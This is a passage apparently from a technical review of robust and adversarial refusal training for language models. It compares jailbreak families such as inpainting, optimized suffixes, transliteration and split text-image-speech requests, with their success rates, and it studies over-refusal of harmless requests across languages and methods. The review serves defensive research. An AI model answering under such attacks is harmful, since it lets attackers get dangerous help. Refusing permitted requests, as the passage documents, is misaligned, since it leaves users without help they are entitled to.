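DAT had by far the lowest any-attack rate on both models, but nearly all of its lead comes from Inpainting. On Llama, attack success rates against MixAT on the other four tests add up to only 10 percent, so without Inpainting its any-attack rate would have been at most 10 percent, compared with at least 8 percent for DAT. Hu and colleagues also used Inpainting to make DAT's training prompts, although for different requests. The results show how much it helps to include the most successful family in training, but they are weaker evidence that DAT protects against families it didn't train on.

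MixAT's any-attack rate on Llama is 15 percent in its own study and 77 percent in Hu and colleagues' study because Hu and colleagues added Inpainting and used different requests and a different judge.

Both parts of the objective mattered. Training on the generated prompts without altering their embeddings lowered Inpainting's success rate to 23 percent, but Best-of-N still succeeded 88 percent of the time. Altering embeddings without training on the generated prompts had the opposite result.

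More varied prompts also helped. Inpainting's success rate fell from 54 to 22 percent as the number of generated prompts per harmful request rose from 1 to 16. That 22 percent is lower than the 32 percent in the main comparison, perhaps because the models in this test complied with only about 40 percent of XSTest requests. The prompts' effectiveness mattered even more than their number. At equal compliance, Inpainting succeeded 22 percent of the time against models trained on the 16 most effective prompts per request, compared with 61 percent against models trained on the 16 least effective.

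DAT protected the models but lowered their compliance on XSTest, from 66.0 to 46.4 percent on Llama and from 74.8 to 46.4 percent on Qwen. On Llama, altering embeddings without the generated prompts also lowered compliance to 46.4 percent, so the wider range of prompts doesn't seem to have caused the drop. Circuit breakers kept compliance high, but their training data included XSTest.

### Whether the most successful attacks are the most useful

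If the group weights follow attack success, group DRO gives most weight to the family that succeeds most often. This makes sense if training on that family improves safety the most. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, examined ten types of attack on Llama 3 8B. They measured how often each type succeeded against the undefended model. They then used each type alone to build an in-context defense, which places example responses to attacks in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The usefulness score, from 0 to 1, measures how safe the defended model was on separate tests:

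| Attack type | Success rate | Rank by success | Usefulness | Rank by usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

The rank correlation between success and usefulness was 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. With ten attack types, a correlation this size is compatible with no relation or with a fairly strong one. The usefulness scores were also close together, with only 0.058 between first and seventh place.

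An attack's usefulness depends on the other attacks in the training set, because a model may learn the same thing from two families. Zhou, Lu and colleagues account for this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. An attack's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which the attacks could join the set. Suppose attack A alone gives a score of 0.5, attack B alone gives 0.4, and both together give 0.6. A adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The same calculation gives B a value of 0.25.

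Even Shapley values don't identify the best set of attacks. In simulations, choosing the three to nine attacks with the highest values achieved 61 to 69 percent of the possible improvement over a random choice. Adding one attack at a time, always the one that most improved the current set, achieved 83 to 85 percent.

The researchers also tested this on Ministral 3 8B, again with an in-context defense. Safety made up 80 percent of the score and avoiding over-refusal the other 20 percent. The defense scored 0.572 when built from the two most successful attacks, below the average of 0.618 for random pairs, and 0.854 when built from a pair chosen one attack at a time. With four attacks, it scored 0.861 using the most successful ones and 0.940 using those chosen one at a time. Choosing four attacks out of ten this way takes 34 evaluations, each of which would be a separate training run if a developer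 applied the method to refusal training.

These comparisons didn't involve changing a model's parameters. Zhou, Lu and colleagues ran adversarial training on another model, but used it to test how well a program could predict the score of an untried set of attacks. DAT's results suggest that successful prompts are more useful than unsuccessful ones within a single family. The two findings are compatible, because a family can contain useful prompts even if its average success rate is low. Before using attack success to set group weights, a developer could train briefly on each family and measure the effect on all the others. Similarly, a weak language may improve more with English examples than with its own.

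### Crossing languages with attack types

An attack that works in one language may fail in another. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, rewrote 385 harmful prompts and 385 harmless counterparts in four ways for each of 18 languages:

- Standard translation translates the whole prompt.
- Code-switching translates only the words that make the prompt harmful and leaves the rest in English.
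- Transliteration translates the prompt and then writes it in a different script.
- Translationese translates the prompt, translates it back into English, and translates it again.

They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Transliteration had opposite effects in different languages:

| Language and model | Standard translation | Transliteration |
|---|---|---|
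| Hindi, Llama 3.1 | 15% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya Expanse | 14% | 98% |
| Yoruba, Qwen 2.5 | 75% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic, Qwen 2.5 | 90% | 0% |

Translationese raised the rates for the first two rows to 48 and 51 percent. Code-switching was more consistent across languages. On Llama, it succeeded 82 percent of the time in Yoruba and 85 percent in Zulu.

Some of these rates may be misleading. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use the Latin alphabet, so romanizing them should change little. The drops to zero may partly reflect how the program converted or judged the text. The study counts an answer as a successful attack unless its judge classifies it as a refusal. Its check for incoherence is based on the answer's language, characters and length, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would count as a success.

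Grouping prompts by language and by attack type separately could miss interactions between the two. Suppose switching from translation to transliteration raises the attack success rate from 15 to 99 percent in one language and lowers it from 90 to 0 percent in another. Averaged over both languages, the rate is 52.5 percent for translation and 49.5 percent for transliteration, so the two attack types look almost equally dangerous.

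Crossing 18 languages with four types gives 72 groups, or 144 if harmful and harmless prompts are grouped separately. Minionese has 385 prompts in each of the 144 groups, or 55,440 in total, but a refusal dataset of 2,000 prompts would have only about 14 per group. A developer could instead merge combinations that behave alike, such as transliterated prompts in well-resourced languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The amount of text available in each language isn't enough to decide which combinations to merge. Attacks that used standard translation into Swahili succeeded about 95 percent of the time on Qwen and Aya, even though Swahili was in the same resource tier as Hindi.

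Ifebi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These worked well in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, even where attacks often succeeded. The models could evidently detect the harm but didn't always refuse. More refusal training might fix that. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers, so putting more weight on refusals is less likely to help.

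### Text, images and speech

Models that accept images, speech and video have the same problem with combinations. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted 520 harmful requests into 11 versions. Some present the whole request as text, speech, an image of the text or a video of it. Others split the request between modalities, so that the text refers to something named only in the image.

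Refusal rates were about 97 percent for single modalities and fell when requests combined them. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 83.7 percent of requests that combined text and speech, 78.9 percent with text and an image, and 74.2 percent with text and video. MiniCPM-o refused only about half of the combined requests. Part of the drop may come from splitting the request rather than from mixing modalities, since the single-modality versions kept the request whole.

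Wang and colleagues then trained small adapters that strengthen a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes refusal more likely. Their method, OmniSteer, uses a balanced training set of text, speech, text with images, and text with video. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests before and after, in percent. Each row uses a different set of requests, so it's best to compare within rows:

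| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni: before | After | MiniCPM-o: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 81.3 | 98.3 | 77.8 | 88.0 |
| Speech | 83.5 | 97.5 | 76.3 | 93.5 |
| Text and image | 75.1 | 99.8 | 56.3 | 98.8 |
| Text and video | 57.9 | 100.0 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| Text, image and speech | 52.5 | 99.9 | 25.5 | 40.9 |
| Text, video and speech | 53.7 | 100.0 | 58.4 | 54.9 |

Balanced training was enough for Qwen on these tests, even for the three-part combinations, which were not in the training set. MiniCPM-o improved greatly on text with video but still answered most harmful requests that combined text, an image and speech. Group weights could not have targeted that combination, just as they cannot target languages missing from the training data.

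Refusing more harmful requests again meant refusing more harmless ones. Qwen's acceptance rate for harmless requests fell from 85.7 to 77.2 percent in text and from 86.0 to 76.0 percent in speech.

Data from one modality can also improve safety in another. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found refusal directions using only text and applied them to images and video in five models, which improved safety without multimodal safety data or further training. Transferring the directions unchanged could make models more likely to refuse harmless images and videos, so their method corrects for this. Neither this study nor OmniSteer trains for the worst modality.

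Modalities are in one respect easier to use as groups than languages are. The same request in text, speech or an image can have the same written refusal as its target, so differences in tokenization and answer length don't distort the comparison of losses. The loss on speech could still be higher because the model misheard the request. Comparing the model's transcript with the original text would show whether it needs better speech recognition or more refusal training.

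## The cost in helpfulness on ordinary requests

In the image and text classification experiments, group DRO lowered average accuracy by only a few points. It could reduce helpfulness far more in refusal training, because a refusal is the right answer to every harmful prompt. If every group contains only harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything has a loss near zero in all of them. Changing the group weights does not prevent this, because refusing minimizes the loss in every group.

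Some real training data come close to this. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) uses "Sorry, I can't do that" as the target answer to every harmful prompt, as does *MixAT*. A model can learn to give this answer regardless of the prompt, so CAT, the 2024 paper's method of training on altered embeddings, also trains on ordinary conversations.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned an uncensored version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful prompts. They then had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. GPT-4o also reworded these harmless prompts until they had little in common with the originals. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused:

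| Test prompts | Before training | Trained only on harmful prompts | Harmless examples given 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Harm removed, loosely reworded | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Training only on harmful prompts produced a model that refused almost everything. Adding harmless examples helped, but the model still refused most prompts that resembled its harmful training data.

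### Why models refuse harmless requests

Xue and colleagues call the harmless parts of a harmful prompt "refusal triggers". In "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", the polite request for help and the plan to make a video are harmless, but training links both to refusing. If every question that the bookshop's chatbot learns to refuse begins with "Who is", it may also refuse "Who is the author?"

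This can happen even when the training data include similar harmless prompts with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain why by measuring how much a model prefers refusing a harmless prompt x:

m = log π(refusal | x) − log π(helpful answer | x)

A small training step on harmful prompts changes m by about

η × ḡ · (g_refuse − g_help)

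Here η is the learning rate, and ḡ is the average gradient on the harmful prompts. g_help is the gradient from the helpful answer to x, and g_refuse is the gradient x would have if its target were a refusal. The dot product measures how strongly two gradients align. Suppose ḡ · g_refuse is 0.6, ḡ · g_help is 0.2 and η is 0.1. Each step then raises m by 0.04. If the gradients stayed the same and nothing counteracted the increase, 50 steps would raise m by 2 and multiply the odds of refusing x by about seven.

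Chen, Hao and colleagues found that in Llama 2, the gradients of harmful prompts resemble each other and so add up over many steps, while those of harmless prompts vary more in direction. The harmful gradients were also closer to the gradients for refusing harmless prompts that look dangerous than to the gradients for answering them. If group DRO gives harmful groups more weight, it strengthens the pull toward refusing. Giving them less weight could make the model less safe, so the researchers leave the harmful gradients unchanged. Instead, they remove the part of the look-alike prompts' gradients that lies along the main refusal directions, and they train the model to represent harmful and look-alike prompts differently. This improved on the next-best method's over-refusal results by up to 14 percent.

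Wrong refusals also vary with the task. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that one direction in a model's internal activity captures refusals of harmful requests whatever the task, while over-refusals follow different directions for different tasks. Harmless training prompts that ask for summaries may therefore do little to reduce wrong refusals of translation requests. Weakening the general tendency to refuse would not solve the problem either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening refusal directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together over the whole range.

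### Over-refusal in different languages

The triggers for false refusals can differ between languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate, which models sometimes refuse by mistake. In Spanish, swear words seemed to cause many of these refusals, with a swear-word ratio above 30 percent for one model. In French the ratio was only 4 to 8 percent, and the paper attributes the refusals to misread meaning instead. Translating a set of harmless English prompts may therefore miss what causes over-refusal in the other language.

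Ordinary questions that don't look dangerous rarely cause refusals. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2.0 percent in Zulu. If its 3,600 answers were split equally among the languages, 6 of its 16 refusals were in Swahili and 8 were in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall. Refusal rates are higher on safety tests. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused an average of 9.8 percent of harmless prompts in low-resource languages.

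Training can also change over-refusal in one language and not in another. Besides the large increase in Olmo's Swahili over-refusals, Neuwinger and colleagues report these rates for harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, in percent before and after their safety training:

| Language | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 10.1 | 6.4 → 5.8 |
| French | 24.0 → 4.8 | 7.3 → 17.4 | 8.4 → 2.7 |
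| Korean | 5.4 → 10.3 | 1.1 → 36.2 | 1.0 → 5.9 |
| Estonian | 10.2 → 8.8 | 0.4 → 43.6 | 5.6 → 5.2 |
| Average without English | 10.3 → 6.3 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 4.5 → 5.3 |

The same data made Apertus safer and more helpful on average but made Olmo much less helpful. A developer who tested Olmo only in English would have seen no change.

Olmo's problem was not a general shortage of harmless data, since the first stage of training gave harmless safety examples 16 percent of the weight and harmful ones 10.5 percent, with general instructions making up the rest. Preference training then reduced average over-refusal outside English from 28.4 to 19.8 percent for Olmo and from 13.4 to 6.3 percent for Apertus. About 91 percent of the preference pairs sampled from Apertus had harmless prompts.

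### Harmless prompts as groups

One remedy is to give each language a harmless group as well as a harmful one. A model that refuses everything then has a high loss on every harmless group, so it no longer minimizes the worst-group loss. As helpful replies usually have higher losses than refusals, however, the harmless groups could take nearly all the weight. The developer could avoid this by basing the weights on error rates:

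score of a harmful group = attack success rate

score of a harmless group = c × over-refusal rate

The constant c sets how much a wrongful refusal counts relative to a harmful answer. After training, Olmo had an attack success rate of 2.0 percent and an over-refusal rate of 43.6 percent in Estonian. With c = 0.5, the harmless Estonian group would score 21.8 and the harmful one 2.0, so further training would put more weight on harmless Estonian prompts. Even with c = 0.1, the harmless group would score higher.

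The choice of harmless prompts matters more than their number. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca with 248 harmless prompts that they made from the harmful training data. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3, in percent:

| Harmless training data | Refusals on five harmless tests, average | Refusals on school mathematics | Attack success on three tests, average |
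|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.5 | 0.0 | 83.4 |
| 22,000 general instructions | 89.6 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| 248 matched prompts | 28.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The matched prompts prevented most of the over-refusals but let a few more attacks succeed. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method can miscount some answers, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 61 points. A harmless Swahili group made of recipes and travel questions might help no more than Alpaca did here.

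### A separate loss for helpfulness

The developer can instead keep ordinary prompts out of the groups and add their loss separately:

worst-group loss on harmful prompts + α × mean loss on ordinary conversations

CAT has this structure, but its first term averages over harmful prompts instead of using the worst group. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the first term as teaching harmless answers under attack and the second as preserving the model's usefulness. In the group version, the group weights don't affect the second term, so a difficult attack family can't take weight away from ordinary conversations.

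The second term is still an average, however, so it can hide poor performance in one language. It also preserves helpfulness only on the kinds of request it includes. The Alpaca experiment used a separate loss of this type, but the model still refused almost every mathematics question.

A penalty for drifting from the original model needs no written answers. Applying it only to harmless prompts avoids the problem described earlier, in which the penalty limits the changes that unsafe languages need most. But the penalty also preserves existing mistakes. Apertus refused 24 percent of the harmless French prompts before training, and a penalty would have made that rate harder to reduce.

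### A limit on over-refusal

The third remedy sets a maximum refusal rate in advance. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) keep a model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe one, subject to two limits. The model's probability of refusing must be above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt.

Each prompt has a multiplier that sets how strongly training enforces its limit. In its simplest form, the update for a safe prompt is

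multiplier ← max( 0, multiplier + η × [ P(refusal) − limit ] )

Suppose the limit is 5 percent and η is 10. If the model refuses the prompt with 25 percent probability, the multiplier rises by 2 at each update. If the probability falls to 3 percent, the multiplier shrinks by 0.2 per update until it reaches zero. All the multipliers can reach zero once the model meets every limit, whereas group weights always sum to one. Hounie and colleagues add a squared penalty to this rule because the simple version can fail when losses are not convex.

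One study used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to compare a safety limit on each prompt with a limit on the average across prompts. With per-prompt limits, the model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's, adjusted for length. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit or the other methods lowered the win rate by 9 percent. In the worst 5 percent of cases, the mean violation of the safety limit was 0.09 with per-prompt limits and 0.31 with an average limit. The helpfulness test used general instructions, so it didn't measure how often the model refused harmless prompts that look dangerous.

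For refusal training in many languages, a developer could minimize the worst-group attack success rate while requiring over-refusal to stay below 5 percent in every language. This needs one multiplier per language instead of one per prompt. If no model can meet the limit in some language, that language's multiplier will keep growing. Hounie and colleagues let training relax a limit in such cases, with a penalty for doing so.

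A limit can also apply to harmful answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty only when expected harm exceeds a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), which chooses among several answers without retraining the model, found that putting more weight on safety after meeting the limit reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Group DRO has no such limit, so training still pushes to lower the worst attack success rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, however many more harmless requests the model refuses, unless groups of harmless requests or another term in the objective prevent it.

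### A dial between average and worst case

The developer can also choose how much to favor the worst cases. One way is to allow any reweighting of the training data whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original data is at most ε. The model then minimizes

λε + (λ + κ) × log E[ exp( loss / (λ + κ) ) ]

E is the ordinary average over the data, κ is a positive constant that keeps the calculation stable, and λ is the non-negative number that makes the whole expression smallest. The sum λ + κ works as a dial. Each loss gets a weight proportional to exp(loss / (λ + κ)), so a large sum makes the weights nearly equal and a small one puts almost all the weight on the highest loss. For the earlier losses of 0.2 in English, 0.5 in Thai and 1.6 in Swahili, with equal amounts of data, the dial has this effect:

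| λ + κ | English weight | Thai weight | Swahili weight | Second term of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

The values in the last column rise from near the average loss, 0.77, toward the maximum, 1.6. In practice, the developer chooses ε and κ, which determine λ. With ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, λ is about 1.3 and Swahili's weight is 0.55.

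### WARDEN

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell et al., 2026) uses this objective in a method called WARDEN. WARDEN reweights individual harmful prompts and needs no group labels, so it is not group DRO. If one prompt in a batch of 64 has a much higher loss than the others, its weight can rise from 1.6 percent to nearly 10 percent when ε = 0.1. WARDEN reweights only the adversarial loss, which measures the model's tendency to give a harmful answer under attack. Any loss on ordinary conversations remains a plain average.

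The researchers added WARDEN to CAT, MixAT and CAPO. CAPO also alters embeddings, but it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It uses no ordinary conversations in training and relies on a comparison with the original model to prevent over-refusal. One version of WARDEN recalculates the best λ at every step, while the other learns λ gradually along with the model.

They tested each model with plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG suffixes and AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak prompts. The table compares each base method with and without WARDEN, in percent. The worst type is the highest of the four attack success rates:

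| Model and base method | λ | Average attack success | Worst type | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | recalculated | 22.62 → 12.13 | 30.0 → 17.5 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | recalculated | 44.12 → 20.63 | 67.5 → 32.5 | 97.5 → 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | learned | 10.00 → 5.62 | 32.5 → 17.5 | 100 → 95.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | learned | 6.25 → 0.00 | 22.5 → 0.0 | 100 → 65.0 |
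| Llama-3-8B, CAT | recalculated | 6.25 → 4.50 | 22.5 → 17.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | learned | 3.13 → 1.25 | 12.5 → 5.0 | 90.0 → 100 |

WARDEN lowered the worst rate in all six comparisons, although it has no labels showing which prompts belong to which attack. On Mistral with CAPO, it halved both the average and the worst rate with little loss of helpfulness. Plain requests had the worst rate both before and after.

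On Zephyr, much of the gain may come from refusing more queries of every kind, since the model answered fewer than half of the harmless ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues describe the Llama 3 model, which answered 65 percent, as the main exception to their good results, but Zephyr's drop was larger. The lack of ordinary conversations in CAPO's training data may not explain Zephyr's drop, since Mistral trained without them too. Training on ordinary conversations doesn't guarantee helpfulness either, since the Llama 3 model did train on them. The problem doesn't show up in knowledge tests. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 58.2 to 56.5 percent.

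These tests used only 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless queries. If no attack of one type succeeds on 40 requests, the true success rate could still be about 7 percent. Llama 3's 65 percent answer rate is 26 of 40 queries, so the true rate could be from about 50 to 80 percent. Zephyr's improvement on AutoDAN, its worst attack type, is five requests and could be due to chance, but its drop from 39 to 19 answered queries is too large to be due to chance. The harmless queries were also simple, so the results provide little evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that look dangerous.

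Giving more weight to the worst case did not always make the model safer. On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was lowest at about ε = 0.1 and rose at larger values, which the researchers attribute to training too much on a few difficult prompts. Attack success also depended on how λ was set. It averaged about 21 percent when the program recalculated λ, 37 percent when it learned λ, and 54 percent when λ stayed at 5, which was worse than CAPO without WARDEN.

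A developer with group labels could put the mean loss of each language or attack family into the same formula. It is unknown whether this would work better than reweighting individual prompts.

### Comparing refusals with harmful answers

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models, tested on three equally common groups of harmful requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success in the three groups | 2%, 5%, 30% | 8%, 9%, 10% |
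| Average attack success | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| Worst-group attack success | 30% | 10% |
| Harmless requests answered | 95% | 85% |

If 1 percent of requests are harmful, 10,000 requests contain 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless ones. Model A wrongly refuses 495 and model B 1,485, a difference of 990. When the harmful requests are spread evenly over the groups, A gives about 12.3 harmful answers and B gives 9.0, so choosing B adds about 300 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it avoids. If attackers always use each model's weakest group, A gives 30 harmful answers and B gives 10, and choosing B adds only about 50 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer avoided.

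In general, the number of wrongful refusals per harmful answer avoided is

(1 − h) × increase in over-refusal / ( h × reduction in attack success )

where h is the share of requests that are harmful. If h is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the two prices rise to about 3,000 and 500. A developer who knows only the attack success and over-refusal rates can't tell which model is better without estimating h and how attackers behave.

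Refusing harmless requests is easiest to justify when a single harmful answer could do great damage. It may be acceptable to leave fifty people without help on a chemistry question in order to withhold one working recipe for a weapon, but not to prevent one rude joke. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a choice of this kind. Fable, the general-use version, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. This limits the loss of helpfulness to a few fields, unlike refusal training for every topic.

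In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi estimates that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 fire on something like 5 percent of ordinary queries, and calls them overeager. Thezvi nevertheless defends putting priority on catching dangerous requests, arguing that the realistic alternative was no access to Fable at all and that a blocked query can still go to the older model Opus. With a fallback like this, a wrongful refusal does much less harm than in the example of models A and B.

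One argument against accepting more refusals of harmless requests is that some models achieve the same safety with fewer. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both had an attack success rate of 0.4 percent on translated prompts from one test set, but Qwen refused 3.5 percent of the matching harmless prompts while GPT-OSS refused 31.8 percent. Newer models don't always improve on both measures. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refuses more. It describes Opus 5 as combining high safety on single harmful requests with some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The drop in XSTest compliance under Distributional Adversarial Training may reflect that method's training data more than an unavoidable tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

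Another objection is that an average can hide unfair differences between languages. Model B's 85 percent could mean that it answers 95 percent of harmless requests in two languages and 65 percent in a third. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that speakers of low-resource languages already get both less protection and less help. In one of their examples, a model refuses a student who asks in Javanese about Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66 but fully answers the same question in English. They warn that wrongful refusals can suppress legitimate questions and push people toward less regulated systems. Their main figures come from one earlier study and, as they acknowledge, need independent replication.

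Lucas and colleagues want developers to publish attack success and false refusal rates for each language, along with the largest gap between languages. Fluent speakers would check the results, and communities would help decide which requests are legitimate.

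## Languages and attacks absent from training

Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups. It does not bound the loss on languages missing from the training data or on attacks invented after training.

Research on domain generalization has produced training objectives meant for conditions that the training data don't include. Two of the best known use differences between the training groups as a clue to which patterns will hold elsewhere.

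### A shortcut that no mixture exposes

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study a task simple enough to calculate by hand in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* A model predicts a label from two clues. The first clue matches the label 75 percent of the time in every environment (this literature's word for a group). The second matches it 90 percent of the time in one training environment, 80 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test environment. In refusal training, the label could be whether a request is harmful, the first clue could be what the request asks for, and the second could be whether it uses role play.

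The table compares the model that average-risk training produces with one that ignores the second clue. The loss is half the squared error:

| Model | Training, 90% | Training, 80% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both clues | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Uses only the first clue | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Group DRO would not select the safer model, because that model's worst training loss is 0.375, compared with 0.269 for the other. The second clue is right 80 to 90 percent of the time in every mixture of the two training environments, so relying on it always lowers the training loss. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that changing the weights won't remove a shortcut if it lowers every weighted average of the losses.

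The difference between the two training losses is a warning, however. When the second clue's reliability drops by 10 points, the first model's loss rises by 0.102. The loss changes linearly with reliability, so a further 70-point drop adds about 0.716, which gives the test loss of 0.985. The test environment equals 8 times the second training environment minus 7 times the first. Group DRO excludes this combination because group weights can't be negative.

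### Penalizing patterns that change

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. If Φ turns a prompt into features and w turns the features into a prediction, the objective is

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e L_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimize L_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

Solving one minimization inside another is hard, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

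minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of L_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if making all the model's outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss. For the model that uses both clues, the slope is about −0.04 in the first training environment, where the model should be more confident, and 0.04 in the second, where it should be less confident. The model that uses only the first clue has a slope of zero in both. The penalties on the two-clue model are only about 0.0018 per environment, so λ has to be nearly 90 before the one-clue model scores better on the objective.

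Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalize differences in the losses themselves. Their method, V-REx, is

minimize over θ: Σ_e L_e(θ) + β × Var( L_1(θ), …, L_m(θ) )

V-REx is a simpler method related to training for the worst mixture when some weights may be negative. In the example, the variance is 0.0026 for the first model and zero for the second, so the second has the lower V-REx objective only when β is above about 120.

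With languages as environments, IRM would train the model to score harm internally so that a given score corresponds to the same probability of a harmful request in English as in Swahili. The same refusal threshold would then be best in both languages. With attack families as environments, a given score would have to correspond to the same probability for a plain request as for one disguised as role play. V-REx only makes the refusal losses more similar across languages or families.

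That makes V-REx poorly suited to languages with different irreducible losses. When no model can bring the Swahili loss below 1.4, as in the earlier example, the losses can be equal only if the English and Thai losses rise to at least 1.4. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish underfitting from noise and may make predictions equally bad everywhere. In their tests, it did poorly when noise levels differed between environments, while IRM succeeded because it doesn't need equal losses. Attack families may suit V-REx better, since the same requests with the same target refusals can appear in every family.

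### How the penalties can fail

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyzed how many environments IRM needs when some features have a fixed relationship with the label and the relationship changes between environments for d_e others. If the data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor with more than d_e environments, under mild conditions. With d_e or fewer, the solution relies on the changing features and has a lower training loss than the right predictor. Ten languages would therefore be enough only if the misleading features of prompts varied in at most nine independent ways. Word choice, politeness, length, script and translation errors already account for several, and real prompts probably have many more.

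Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear models is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that matches the right predictor near the training environments and the average-risk solution everywhere else. With 500 changing features and one choice of the constants in the proof, it differs from the right predictor on at most about one training example in six million, so its penalty is very small. On an environment far enough from the training ones, it almost always predicts what the average-risk model would. They extend the result to V-REx and similar methods. They prove that such a predictor exists and has a nearly optimal objective value, but not that training a real network would find it.

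Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail even on the two-clue task. They made the first clue 90 percent reliable everywhere and the second 80 and 75 percent reliable in training, again falling to 10 percent in the test. These are the losses, where "strict IRMv1" means that the penalty has to be exactly zero:

| Method | Training, 80% | Training, 75% | Test, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
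| IRM as first defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Strict IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Strict IRMv1 relies on the second clue more than average-risk training does. Its penalty depends only on whether scaling a predictor's outputs would lower the loss, and for some predictors that use the second clue, the penalty is zero in every environment. Adding training environments doesn't help if the second clue is right more than 72 percent of the time in each of them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the same structure, IRMv1 did about as well as average-risk training.

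With finite data, measured correlations also always differ slightly from the true ones, so there may be no useful predictor that satisfies the IRM condition exactly. In one example, shifting the reliabilities by half a percentage point or less made strict IRMv1 return a predictor that always outputs zero. A softer penalty avoids this, but the developer then has to choose λ without data from the test environment.

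### The benchmark record

Choosing settings by looking at test results explains much of IRM's early success. Colored MNIST is a set of red and green handwritten digits whose color predicts the label in training but misleads in the test. On this dataset, Krueger and colleagues report test accuracies of 68.7 percent for V-REx, 66.9 for IRM, 22.3 for group DRO and 17.1 for average-risk training. However, they took their settings from Arjovsky and colleagues, who had used test results to choose them for IRM.

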